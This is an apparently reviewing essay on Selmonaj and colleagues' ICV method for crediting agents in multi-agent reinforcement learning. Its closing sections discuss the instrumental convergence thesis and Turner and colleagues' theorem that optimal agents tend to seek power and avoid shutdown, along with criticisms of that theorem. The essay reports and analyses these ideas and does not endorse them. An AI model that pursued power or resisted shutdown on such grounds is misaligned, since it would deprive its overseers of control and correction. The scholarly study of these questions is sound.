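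Small differences between policies barely affect the similarity, as the second row shows. The divergence also violates the triangle inequality, which says that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. The divergence between 1/0 and 0/1 is 1, but the divergences from 1/0 to 0.5/0.5 and from 0.5/0.5 to 0/1 add up to only 0.623. *HyperMARL* (2024) measures how much the policies in a team differ using the square root of the divergence, which does satisfy the inequality. The agreement score only adds and subtracts similarities, so it does not need a true distance. Taking the root would, however, give small differences more weight.

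The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores how the actions are numbered. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes three agents that always choose actions 1, 4 and 5. The Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move, puts the first two agents three times as far apart as the last two, though the numbers are only labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 for every pair. But it would still be 1 for the last two agents if actions 4 and 5 had almost the same effect in the game.

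### Exchanging positions

Agents in different places may need different actions to carry out the same plan. Suppose player 1 stands to the left of an apple and moves right with probability 0.9, while player 2 stands to the right of it and moves left with probability 0.9. Their action probabilities have a similarity of only 0.469, even though both are heading for the apple. If each would also head for it from the other's position, they agree completely.

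Selmonaj and colleagues therefore put both agents in the same position before comparing them. Let $s^{(j)}$ be the state as agent $j$ observes it, and let $\mathcal{J}$ be the similarity. The agreement score, which they call consensus, is

$$\nu_c(\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma, s) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}^i_\sigma} \Big[\mathcal{J}\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^{(j)}),\, \pi^j(\cdot \mid s^{(j)})\big) + \mathcal{J}\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^{(i)}),\, \pi^j(\cdot \mid s^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

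The term with $s^{(j)}$, which Selmonaj and colleagues call others-consensus, measures whether agent $i$ would act as its co-player does if it were in the co-player's place. The term with $s^{(i)}$, which they call self-consensus, measures whether the co-player would act as agent $i$ does if it were in agent $i$'s place. An observer can also use either term alone. Agent $i$'s contribution is the change in the score over its sub-step. If its move raises one of the similarities from 0.469 to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, its contribution is 0.531.

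Opponents get a dissimilarity score, which replaces each similarity with the divergence. For each co-player, the two scores always add up to 2, so an action that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The dissimilarity score therefore adds no information, but it gives positive credit to actions that increase the divergence, on the reasoning that a fleeing agent, for example, should act differently from its pursuers.

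The self-consensus term can change without any influence on a co-player. If agent $i$ walks into a corridor with only one exit, every policy placed there may favour the same direction, so agent $i$ earns credit even if the co-player's policy at its own position hasn't changed. Only the others-consensus term includes that policy, and even that term can stay the same when the policy changes. If player 2 switches from left to right and player 1 would have made the same switch in player 2's position, their similarity is 1 both before and after.

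The agreement score therefore does not reliably detect the switch that exposed the weakness of the certainty score. A direct test would compare player 2's policy before and after the sub-step. Selmonaj and colleagues use such a comparison to measure strategy change in simulated football. All the players on the team share one policy network, and the measure is the divergence between that network's outputs in two successive states. It has nearly the same symbol as the dissimilarity score, but it does not measure whether two agents would act alike.

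### Agents with different roles, observations or actions

Exchanging positions is simplest when all the agents have the same kinds of observations and the same actions. The divergence requires a common list of actions. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) defines it on such a list and uses it to keep a population of policies diverse. If one agent can heal and another can attack, an observer could combine their lists and give each agent zero probability for the actions it lacks. But two agents with no actions in common would then have a similarity of zero in every state, and neither could receive credit for agreement.

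Observations raise a similar problem, because one agent's network may not accept another's inputs. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that distances between agents become hard to calculate when the agents' variables differ. Hu and colleagues pad the observations to a common format and train a network to translate each agent's action probabilities into a shared internal representation. They can then compare agents with different action sets, but Selmonaj and colleagues wanted to avoid training an additional model.

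A goalkeeper's policy may never have received a striker's observations during training, even if both agents' observations have the same format. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, warn that changes in a policy's output have no clear interpretation if its input is not a valid state. The striker's position is valid for the striker, but the goalkeeper's output for that position may still reflect how its network extrapolates rather than a strategy it has learned.

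Agents that share a network pose the opposite problem. If they differ only in what they observe, giving them the same observation makes their policies identical, so the agreement score never changes. Many systems add the agent's number to its observation so that one network can produce several roles, as *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) describes. The definition of the agreement score doesn't specify whether an agent placed in another's position also takes that agent's number, so the observer has to decide. If it does, the agents agree perfectly, but if each keeps its own number, the score compares their roles.

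### Proposition 3 and the best response

Selmonaj and colleagues' Proposition 3 says that an action increases agreement if its contribution is zero or more, though a contribution of zero leaves agreement unchanged. It adds that an action with the largest contribution is a best response in terms of alignment with the co-players' strategies. In game theory, a best response is the action that maximises an agent's payoff given what the others do:

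$$a^{i*} = \arg\max_{a^i \in \mathcal{A}^i} u^i(a^i, a^{-i}).$$

The proof sets the payoff $u^i$ equal to the agreement score. The score before the sub-step is the same for every action, so the action that raises agreement most also leads to the highest agreement. This is correct, but it follows directly from the choice of payoff, and the proof does not use the game's reward.

Agreement and reward can favour opposite moves. Suppose player 1 earns reward only for red apples and player 2 only for blue ones. Player 1 can step up to a red apple or back into a corridor. At the apple, player 1 would collect it with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.1, so the similarity is 0.469. In the corridor, both would head for the same exit, so the similarity is 1. If nothing changes at player 2's position, stepping back is the "best response", although it takes player 1 away from its reward.

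Cooperative tasks can also reward such differences. In Hu and colleagues' spread task, 15 agents in three colours must each go to the landmark of their own colour. In a football scenario from *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, the learning agents split up to tackle both the ball and the opponent. Training methods sometimes reward agents for disagreeing. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on Trajectory Diversity, which adds the Jensen-Shannon divergence to its training objective to produce a varied population of partners. Selmonaj and colleagues cite Trajectory Diversity as a precedent for their measure, but they reverse the sign for teammates.

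An observer needs a simulator to try all of agent $i$'s actions before calling one a best response, even in this limited sense, just as with mutual information. Whether an action is a best response may also depend on the order of play, because the group of followers and the intermediate state both depend on it.

### The value score and Proposition 1

To test whether certainty and agreement have anything to do with success, Selmonaj and colleagues compare them with a score based on the critics' estimates of future reward:

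$$\nu_v(\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma, s) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}^i_\sigma} V^j(s).$$

With a shared critic, the score is the single estimate $V(s)$ instead of a sum, so the choice of critic affects the size of the credit. Suppose three agents share a reward and agent 1's move always raises its expected value by 0.2. Agent 1's ICV for the move is 0.2 with a shared critic, but 0.3 with three separate critics that give identical estimates. The second value is higher because agent 1 has an average of 1.5 followers in the orders that count, which are those where it isn't last.

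Proposition 1 identifies the change in this score with a form of advantage. The advantage of a joint action is the amount by which the expected reward after it, both immediate and future, exceeds the value of the starting state. The sampled advantage uses the single next state that the game reached:

$$\hat{\Lambda}^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) = R^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma V^j(s_{t+1}) - V^j(s_t).$$

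If the critic's estimate rises from 5 to 6 without any reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the sampled advantage is 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94. The proof applies this formula to one sub-step. The reward is zero because the Sequential Value Markov Game gives none between sub-steps, and there is no discount because no time step passes. The advantage is therefore $V^j(s_{t,(k)}) - V^j(s_{t,(k-1)})$, or 1 in the example. Summing this difference over the followers gives the change in the value score.

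Leaving out the reward matters when the team earns it. Suppose player 1 picks up a coin worth 1 to the team, and no further reward is available. A good critic might estimate the value at 0.95 just before the pickup and 0 afterwards. The ordinary sampled advantage is 1 + 0 − 0.95 = +0.05, but the value score falls by 0.95. If player 2 has yet to move in the order of play, player 1 gets a large negative credit for collecting the coin. In games where rewards are rare, this affects only the few moves that decide the outcome.

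### The critic between sub-steps

Selmonaj and colleagues give a further caveat in an appendix. The critic learned its estimates in a game where all agents move at once, so it evaluates an intermediate state as if they were all about to choose new actions there, although they have already chosen and some of their actions have yet to take effect. The value score therefore estimates what the expected reward would be if a new round of play began in that state.

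Suppose player 1 steps into a cell that player 2 is also about to enter. The critic may give the intermediate state a high value because player 2 would normally see player 1 there and go around. But player 2's action is already chosen, so the two collide, and player 1 can still get positive credit for its step.

The estimates are also not Bellman-consistent from one sub-step to the next, meaning that the value of a state need not equal the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They cannot be consistent in general, because the same arrangement of agents can occur at the start of a round or in the middle of one, with different agents still to move. Selmonaj and colleagues explain that a consistent version would have to include the sub-step number and the order of play in the state, and would need a new critic trained with rewards divided among the sub-steps.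 They use the existing critic because they want a method that needs no further training.

The critic's estimates also guided the policies' training, so its values are not an independent check on the policies. Some of the correspondence between a policy's certainty and the critic's value may come from their joint training.

### Shapley values for a single agent

For the use of a critic as a fixed predictor, Selmonaj and colleagues rely on Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, who studied single agents. The players in their Shapley calculation are the features of a state, such as an agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. For a set $K$ of known features with values $z_K$, they define two characteristic functions:

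$$v_V(K) = \sum_{z'} p^\pi(z' \mid z_K)\, V(z'), \qquad v_\pi(K) = \sum_{z'} p^\pi(z' \mid z_K)\, \pi(a \mid z').$$

Here $p^\pi(z' \mid z_K)$ is how often the agent is in state $z'$, among the states that match the known features. The functions average the value and the probability of action $a$ over those states.

Beechey and colleagues found that Shapley values based on $v_V$ explain what the value function predicts, but not how the agent behaves or how well it performs. In one small grid, going north is always the best action. Two cells have a value of 8 and the two cells above them have a value of 9, so an observer who knows neither coordinate expects 8.5. In a lower cell, learning the $y$ coordinate lowers that expectation to 8, so $y$ gets a credit of −0.5, even though the agent would go north and earn 8 whether or not it knew the coordinate.

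Their tic-tac-toe example shows the opposite error. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so every state has a value of zero and no square gets any credit. Yet the agent may need to see two of the opponent's marks to know that it must block a third.

Shapley values based on $v_\pi$ explain the agent's choices, but a feature can change a choice without affecting the result. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where both routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets a lot of credit for the decision but contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

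Selmonaj and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as proof that the value-based score is a valid predictor of feature contributions. They also point out that their method evaluates complete states rather than subsets of features, so the result does not carry over directly. The distinction between prediction and performance still applies. A rise in the value score means that the critic predicts more reward for the co-players, and a match with the certainty score links that prediction to their behaviour, but neither establishes that the action brought the team any reward.

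Beechey and colleagues measure performance separately. They hide some features from the agent in one state, let it act on the remaining features, and measure the reward it earns while following its normal policy in all other states. In the tic-tac-toe position, the opponent's two marks now get the most credit. A comparable test for a team would replay the game with one agent's action changed and compare the rewards. This would require a simulator and the reward signal that the ICV is meant to work without.

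## What the experiments found

Selmonaj and colleagues applied the ICV to trained agents in three games. They had both the policies and the critics in every game, so they could check whether the certainty and agreement scores can substitute for the value score.

| Game | Type | Use of the ICV | Episodes | Largest ICV before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | Cooperative | Online | 500 | About 0.06 |
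| Tag | Mixed-motive | Offline | 500 | 0.08 |
| Google Research Football | Competitive | Offline | 50, of 3,000 steps each | 0.04 |

Before plotting the results, Selmonaj and colleagues normalised each characteristic function and then divided all the ICVs in a game by the largest one, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel and leave low averages. A plotted value of 1 therefore means an average effect of about 0.06 per time step in foraging and 0.04 per interval in football. The researchers don't say how they normalised the functions, so readers can't convert these numbers back into bits. If the normalised scores run from 0 to 1, the strongest average effect in football was about 4 per cent of the range.

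A small average can still reflect strong influence. If a co-player's certainty climbs from 0 to 1 over a 20-step episode, it gains only 0.05 per step on average. But the scaled plots look equally tall whether the agents in a game affect one another strongly or hardly at all. Readers have to multiply by the constant to find the size of an effect, and the result still depends on episode length.

### Surrounding an apple

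In level-based foraging, the three agents move around a grid and earn a reward only if they surround one apple and load it together, so much of the task is choosing the same apple. Each agent has its own critic, which takes the whole state as input.

Selmonaj and colleagues first analyze a single move, in which agent 1 steps right from the starting position and ends up directly below an apple. The policies of all three agents become more certain, and all three critics predict more reward. They explain that agent 1's new position makes it clearer to the other agents where to go. Agent 1 changes only how much its teammates' existing moves are worth, and opens no new path as player 1 did in the key-and-lock grid.

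Selmonaj and colleagues then follow the agents through an episode and plot each one's value estimate, policy entropy, and number of actions worth taking. An action counts as worth taking if its advantage is zero or more when the other agents' actions stay the same. As the value estimate rose, entropy and the number of worthwhile actions tended to fall. They call this a "reasonable correspondence" and take it as support for their view that certainty can matter more than having many choices.

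The count of worthwhile actions is not fully independent of entropy, because an action's advantage is measured against the agent's average return under its own policy. For example, an agent might have the same four actions in two states, worth 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. In the first state it chooses each action equally often, so its expected return is 0.65, and two actions are worth at least that much. In the second it chooses the best action 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time, so its expected return is 0.93, and only one action is worth that much. Value is therefore higher in the second state, while entropy and the count are lower, even though the actions are worth the same in both.

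The passage of time could also produce the pattern. In a successful episode, discounting makes the expected reward grow as the agents approach an apple, and their policies may well become more certain too. Two curves that both rise over an episode will look alike even if the moves that raise one are largely unrelated to the moves that raise the other.

The ICVs avoid part of this problem because they measure the change over one agent's sub-step. Averaged over 500 episodes, the agents' moves raised their co-players' value and certainty and reduced the co-players' number of worthwhile actions. However, these averages don't show that value and certainty rose on the same moves. Suppose four moves change a co-player's value by 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0, and its certainty by 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.4. Both changes average 0.2, but value and certainty never rise on the same move.

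The self-consensus term, an agreement score that measures whether the other agents would act like the acting agent in its position, rose after agents 0 and 1 moved. Selmonaj and colleagues infer that these two acted as the others anticipated, and that agent 2 followed different strategies despite having the same role. The others-consensus term, also an agreement score, fell slightly, mainly for agents 0 and 2. The team reads this as a sign that the agents waiting for their sub-steps did not get quite what they preferred.

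Agent 2 may have learned a different way to play, or it may just have spent more time in positions that leave the choice open, since walking into a corridor with one exit also raises the self-consensus term. Testing all three policies on the same positions would distinguish these explanations, but Selmonaj and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not report whether agent 2 would still stand out in a team from another training run.

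### Predators and prey

In Tag, predators try to catch prey. The game is part of the Multi-Particle Environment, a collection of small simulations in which agents move around a plane. Selmonaj and colleagues class Tag as mixed-motive because the agents' individual rewards give them reasons both to cooperate and to compete. As before, each agent has its own critic, but this time the researchers computed the ICVs offline.

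The first plot shows one prey's certainty and value over a single episode, and the two are reasonably aligned. The prey's policy also differs strongly from the predators' policies throughout, as expected, since the prey should run away from them. Some of this difference may arise only because the comparison puts the prey's network in a predator's position, where it never had to act in training.

Selmonaj and colleagues average the results over 500 episodes, dividing each agent's co-players into teammates and opponents. They report results for one predator and one prey because agents on the same side are interchangeable. When the prey moves, its average effect on value corresponds to its effects on certainty and on agreement with other prey. Its moves also reduce the difference between the policies of prey and predators, which the researchers did not expect. This is compatible with the large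 difference in the single episode, because the predators' moves increase it and could offset the reduction.

A predator's approach makes the prey more certain about which action to take and lowers the prey's value. The prey probably has fewer sensible directions to flee in, so its policy concentrates on those that remain. An opponent who cornered player 2 on the key-and-lock grid would have the same effect.

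The effect of a predator on other predators is harder to establish, because the symbols in the paper's text do not fit its argument. Selmonaj and colleagues write that predators benefit from being less certain and keeping their choices open when they engage prey. As evidence, they cite a rise in the agreement score, $\nu_c$, and a fall in the certainty score, $\nu_p$, but more agreement would not show that the predators benefit. In their next sentence, they cite the agreement score as evidence that predators behave slightly differently from one another, which suggests that the score fell.

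Both sentences make sense if the first $\nu_c$ is a misprint for $\nu_v$, the value score. One predator's move would then raise the other predators' value and lower their certainty, while their policies became slightly less alike. The claim that predators gain from open choices depends on this correction, which is inferred from the wording.

| Agent that moves | Agents it affects | Effect on their certainty | Effect on their value |
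|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Co-players | In line with value | In line with certainty |
| Predator | Prey | Rises | Falls |
| Predator | Other predators | Falls | Rises, if $\nu_c$ is a misprint for $\nu_v$ |

Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that the certainty score largely behaves as expected but may signal both positive and negative contributions. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Someone who had access only to the policies and interpreted certainty as help would wrongly conclude that predators help the prey they chase, and might penalise predators for helping each other.

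They suggest that domain knowledge can fill the gap. In foraging, an observer who knows that agents must load apples can treat growing certainty about loading as a good sign. In tag, knowing who is chasing whom helps an observer interpret the prey's certainty correctly, but not the predators', because the predators are on the same side and apparently do better when they are less certain.

### A football match with two goals

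Google Research Football simulates whole matches. Selmonaj and colleagues used TiZero, a strong set of agents that its developers trained on a sequence of tasks and through self-play, in which agents play against versions of themselves. The agents share one critic and one policy network, and the policy network gives them different roles according to each agent's number.

Selmonaj and colleagues simplify the ICV for this game by processing all the opponents first, then the teammates, and finally the ball player or striker, rather than processing players one by one in random orders. The scores therefore can't show which defender mattered, and the ball player gets no credit for its own moves because it always comes last. The researchers track the ball player's value, certainty and strategy change, which is the divergence between its policies before and after each sub-step.

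With a fixed order, the group that moves later gets the credit for anything that requires both groups. Suppose a defender steps out of line and a teammate runs into the gap, and neither move alone would raise the expected reward. The opponents' sub-step then has no effect on value, and the teammates' sub-step receives the entire gain. The ball is as hard to assign to a sub-step as the lock and the apples, and Selmonaj and colleagues do not specify when it moves. If it moves last, the critic has to evaluate states in which players have already reacted to a pass that has not yet happened.

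Their first result is an annotated history of one match, from random seed 175, with states two time steps apart. They pick out three passages:

- The team loses the ball near the penalty area and wins it back. Certainty falls and strategy change rises.
- The opponents score. Value drops, and strategy change rises sharply.
- The team scores. Just before the goal, the opponents' moves lower the ball player's value and certainty, while the teammates' moves make it more decided about shooting.

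The last passage best shows what the method can add to a plot of the value estimate alone. There, the method distinguishes the opponents' pressure from the teammates' support, and both effects fit the events on the pitch. The second passage is a weaker illustration because the players return to their own halves for the kick-off after a goal. Any competent policy would change after such a sudden move, so the jump in strategy change need not mean that the team adapted its strategy to the goal.

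Selmonaj and colleagues explain the curves in each passage with events they already know. They hope such histories will let observers learn about a match without watching it. To test this, someone could mark the interesting passages from the curves alone and then check them against the match, including how often the curves move the same way when little happens. One match with three selected passages is not enough to show whether observers could do this. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that certainty and strategy change do not strictly match value here.

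Selmonaj and colleagues then average over 50 matches, using states five steps apart, which gives 600 intervals per match. For the attack, made up of a centre forward and a midfielder on either side, they report that credit for certainty again correlates with effects on value. The opponents' moves lowered the right midfielder's certainty, and the teammates' moves raised the left midfielder's. They see signs of slight insecurity on the right side of the team, but do not test whether the difference between the two sides is larger than chance would produce.

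Long matches also limit how large the average combined effect can be. For one fixed player, the effects of the opponents, the teammates and the player's own group add up to the change in that player's score over an interval. Over 600 successive intervals, these changes sum to the difference between the player's final and first scores. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the combined effect averages at most 1/600, or about 0.002, far less than the scaling constant of 0.04. A larger average effect by the opponents on a player's certainty would therefore require a nearly equal and opposite effect by the player's own side. When the opponents' and teammates' effects have opposite signs, part of the contrast may come from this limit on the total.

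On average, neither opponents nor teammates noticeably affected the ball player's value or certainty, though its strategy changed a lot. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as robustness, meaning that the ball player withstands disturbances by frequently adapting its strategy.

The way these quantities average could produce the same result. Changes in value and certainty can be positive or negative, so they may cancel over a match. Strategy change is measured by a divergence, which is never negative, so it cannot cancel. Suppose, with two actions for simplicity, that the opponents' moves switch the ball player's policy back and forth between 0.5/0.5 and 0.9/0.1. Its certainty alternately rises and falls by 0.531 bits, so the average change is zero, while the strategy change is 0.147 bits every time. This ball player is not robust, since the opponents control how certain it is. Averaging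 the absolute changes in value and certainty would distinguish this case from one in which the opponents have little influence.

### Missing comparisons

In all three games, Selmonaj and colleagues judge from plots how well the scores match. They report no correlation coefficient or significance test, although their data would allow both. Every sub-step yields a change in certainty and a change in value for the same co-player, and 500 episodes contain thousands of such pairs. A simple baseline would pair each change in certainty with a change in value from the same time step of another episode. If the real pairs matched no better than these, the correspondence would come from the general course of an episode rather than from individual moves.

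The value score is also a weak standard. It comes from critics that guided the policies' training, and Selmonaj and colleagues do not compare the ICVs with the number of apples a team collects or the matches it wins. Apart from the goals in the annotated match, nothing in the results connects a high score to success in the game. The claim that the ICV reliably credits behaviour that makes success more likely therefore depends on whether the critics are right.

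They describe their method as an extension of earlier attribution methods that use rewards, but they do not compare it with any of them in experiments. The foraging game would have been convenient for such a comparison, because *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* had applied explanation tools to agents trained with a range of methods there and in a simulated warehouse. Even a comparison with a crude measure, such as whether a move brings an agent closer to the nearest apple, would have helped to show what the ICV adds.

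None of the experiments has a known right answer, either. The key-and-lock grid would provide one, since its designer decides which lock is useful, but the paper uses it only as an illustration. In *EXPOSURE*, Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested a related method for single agents on tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, where they could compute exact Shapley values. The method attributes uncertainty about future reward to the features that an agent observes, and it gave more accurate explanations of both the expected reward and its uncertainty. A similar test of the ICV on a small grid would reveal errors from sampling only some of the orders, but judging whether a co-player's certainty is a good sign would still require the designer's knowledge of the game.

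Researchers have also tested explanations of multi-agent systems by having agents or people use them. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules about when to do what from trained teams, then had agents follow them in place of their policies. Agents following the rules achieved 93 per cent of the original performance, so the rules must have captured most of what mattered for the task. A study with 31 participants supported the rules' clarity and usefulness. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) produced summaries of how agents cooperate and answers to questions about their behaviour. In user studies, these helped people answer questions about the agents correctly.

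An ICV scores past actions, so agents cannot carry it out as a strategy, but one could test whether it predicts anything. If an agent with a high ICV contributes more, replacing it with one that acts at random should hurt the team more than replacing an agent with a low ICV. Observers could also try to pick out the most helpful player in a recorded episode, with and without the scores. Selmonaj and colleagues report neither test.

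### Code and replication

Selmonaj and colleagues give a GitHub address for their Python code, but web searches did not find the repository. The football study required the full TiZero model, which its developers let them use, so repeating it would require the same access. Foraging and tag should be easier to repeat, because small teams of agents can be trained from scratch with published methods. No independent replication, extension or published criticism of the experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

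## What the results say about convergent instrumental behaviour

Selmonaj and colleagues built a score for certainty partly because they doubted the common view that intelligent agents do well to keep their options open. They quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices", and ask whether more choices help trained agents succeed. In the foraging game, the agents became more certain as their expected reward rose, which looks like evidence against von Foerster's view. Whether it also counts against the formal results about keeping options open depends on what those results cover and on what counts as an option.

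### The instrumental convergence thesis

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual examples: survival, protection of one's final goals from change, resources, information, better reasoning and open options. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and a machine that makes paperclips would both fail at their tasks if somebody destroyed them. Most of these means are forms of power, in the broad sense of an ability to influence what happens.

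Bostrom's thesis is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this reasoning to AI systems, arguing that by default they would have incentives to gain and keep power because power helps them reach their objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the step from usefulness to pursuit. It argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one of them, so a means can be useful for many goals without being worth what an agent would give up for it. For example, most people could use more money, but few give up everything else to get it.

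### Turner and colleagues' theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for a single agent in a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player. The process has finitely many states and actions, and the results of actions may be partly random. The environment stays fixed while the reward function, which gives each state a number, varies. The agent follows an optimal policy for each reward function.

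Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function, shuffling its values among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to a cell it can never leave, or right to a room with exits to two such cells. If it cares only about average reward in the long run, only its final cell matters. When all the states have different rewards, the left cell has the highest reward of the three in a third of the shuffled versions, and one of the right-hand cells does in the rest. At least as many versions must favour right as left, because swapping the left cell's reward with that of a right-hand cell turns any version that favours left into one that favours right.

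The general theorem also concerns agents that maximise average reward. For them, a long-run behaviour is the share of time that the agent ends up spending in each state, and it is worthwhile if it is strictly the best for at least one reward function. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run behaviours available from the current state. Suppose that some swap of states turns every behaviour in $D'$ into one in $D$, and that the behaviours in the two sets share no states with the agent's other worthwhile behaviours. Then, for every reward function $R$,

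$$\#\{R' : D \text{ is optimal and } D' \text{ is not}\} \;\geq\; \#\{R' : D' \text{ is optimal and } D \text{ is not}\},$$

where $R'$ runs over the shuffled versions of $R$, and a set is optimal if it contains an optimal behaviour. If $D$ also contains a worthwhile behaviour without a counterpart in $D'$, it wins outright in at least some cases.

Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular state that they could stay in forever, provided there are others. Shutdown is often a single state of this kind, so most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where moving towards a ghost leads to one "game over" state and moving away keeps thousands of long-run behaviours available. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. A related result covers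 agents that discount later rewards, whatever the discount rate, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which everything the agent could do after one action has a copy among the things it could do after the other.

Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, which they write in capitals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

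Here $V^*_R$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula averages this value over many reward functions, leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a permanent state, meaning one the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other, permanent state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

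This measure doesn't make seeking power optimal by definition. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

### Criticisms and replies

The theorem has a narrow scope. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Their count also weights every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. They reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that theorems of this kind assume an agent that adds up rewards over time in a particular type of environment, so they offer limited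 support for a thesis about many kinds of goals and situations. He reports that David Thorstad went further in 2024 and denied that these theorems strongly support worries about catastrophic risk from AI.

J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow warns that a careless definition of power makes the thesis trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, it is useful by definition.

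Tarsney defines power without reference to the agent's own ends. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. At each position, an agent has a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about through its later choices. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. Tarsney compares three ways one position can give more power than another.

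| The stronger position | A random agent's choice between the two |
|---|---|
| Offers every lottery that the other offers, and more | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| Offers every lottery near those of the other, in all directions | Almost certain to choose the stronger position |
| Offers every lottery that the other offers, and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |

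The last row cannot be strengthened. Suppose that going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Down has more power by the relabelling test, because exchanging the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway, so the split stays even.

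Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that, under the first two results, an agent may also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a stronger position. Under the second, it certainly will if the risk is small enough. The results also cover some familiar examples, such as self-preservation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation it could have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing.

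He concludes that the thesis contains an element of truth, but he does not claim it has much predictive power. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so we can't say which choice leaves an agent in a stronger position without knowing its goals. He finds the thesis more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, which agents on a small foraging grid are far from having.

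### One agent with one goal

Selmonaj and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' theorem as evidence that access to many future states is useful during training, and ask whether it is also useful to trained agents as they act. The theorem doesn't separate training from acting, since it describes optimal policies regardless of how the agent obtained them. The question is still reasonable, because an agent with a single fixed goal may not need many choices. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that using a favourable situation with confidence can be more useful than having many choices.

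A fall in policy entropy, however, is not evidence against the theorem. The most basic reason is that the theorem concerns what is optimal for most reward functions, and a trained agent has only one. At the junction, an agent whose reward lies in the left cell should go left. If every foraging agent gave up options on its way to an apple, their shared reward function could be among the minority for which giving up options is optimal.

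Policy entropy also doesn't show whether an agent is keeping its options open. The optimal policies in the theorem are deterministic, so their entropy is zero in every state, whether the agent heads for the room with two exits or the single cell on the left.

The theorem also doesn't require options to last. An agent that turns right at the junction has more options than the alternative offers, but it uses them up when it enters one of the two cells, because it can't leave. The same may be true of a foraging agent that explores the open grid before settling next to an apple. The foraging curves compare successive moments along a single path, while the theorem compares different actions from the same state.

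The prediction can still be tested in a game with teammates if their policies are frozen and the remaining agent observes the full state. The teammates' responses then become part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Researchers could shuffle the rewards among the states many times, train a new agent on each version, and count how often it takes the action that leaves more long-run behaviours open to it. The study used only one set of rewards in each of its three games, so its results cannot provide this count.

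### Three meanings of "options"

The dispute also depends on the meaning of "options", which can be the states an agent could reach, the spread of its policy over actions, or its ability to achieve many different goals. In the key-and-lock example, these change in different directions. Suppose player 2 can reach and stay in 4 cells while the lock is shut and 8 once it is open, with the same invented policies as before. For the last row of the table, suppose also that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and that only the final cell matters.

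| Meaning of "options" | Measure | Lock shut | Lock open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | Empowerment | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Spread of the policy | Entropy | 1.57 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Ability to achieve many goals | POWER | 0.80 | 0.89 |

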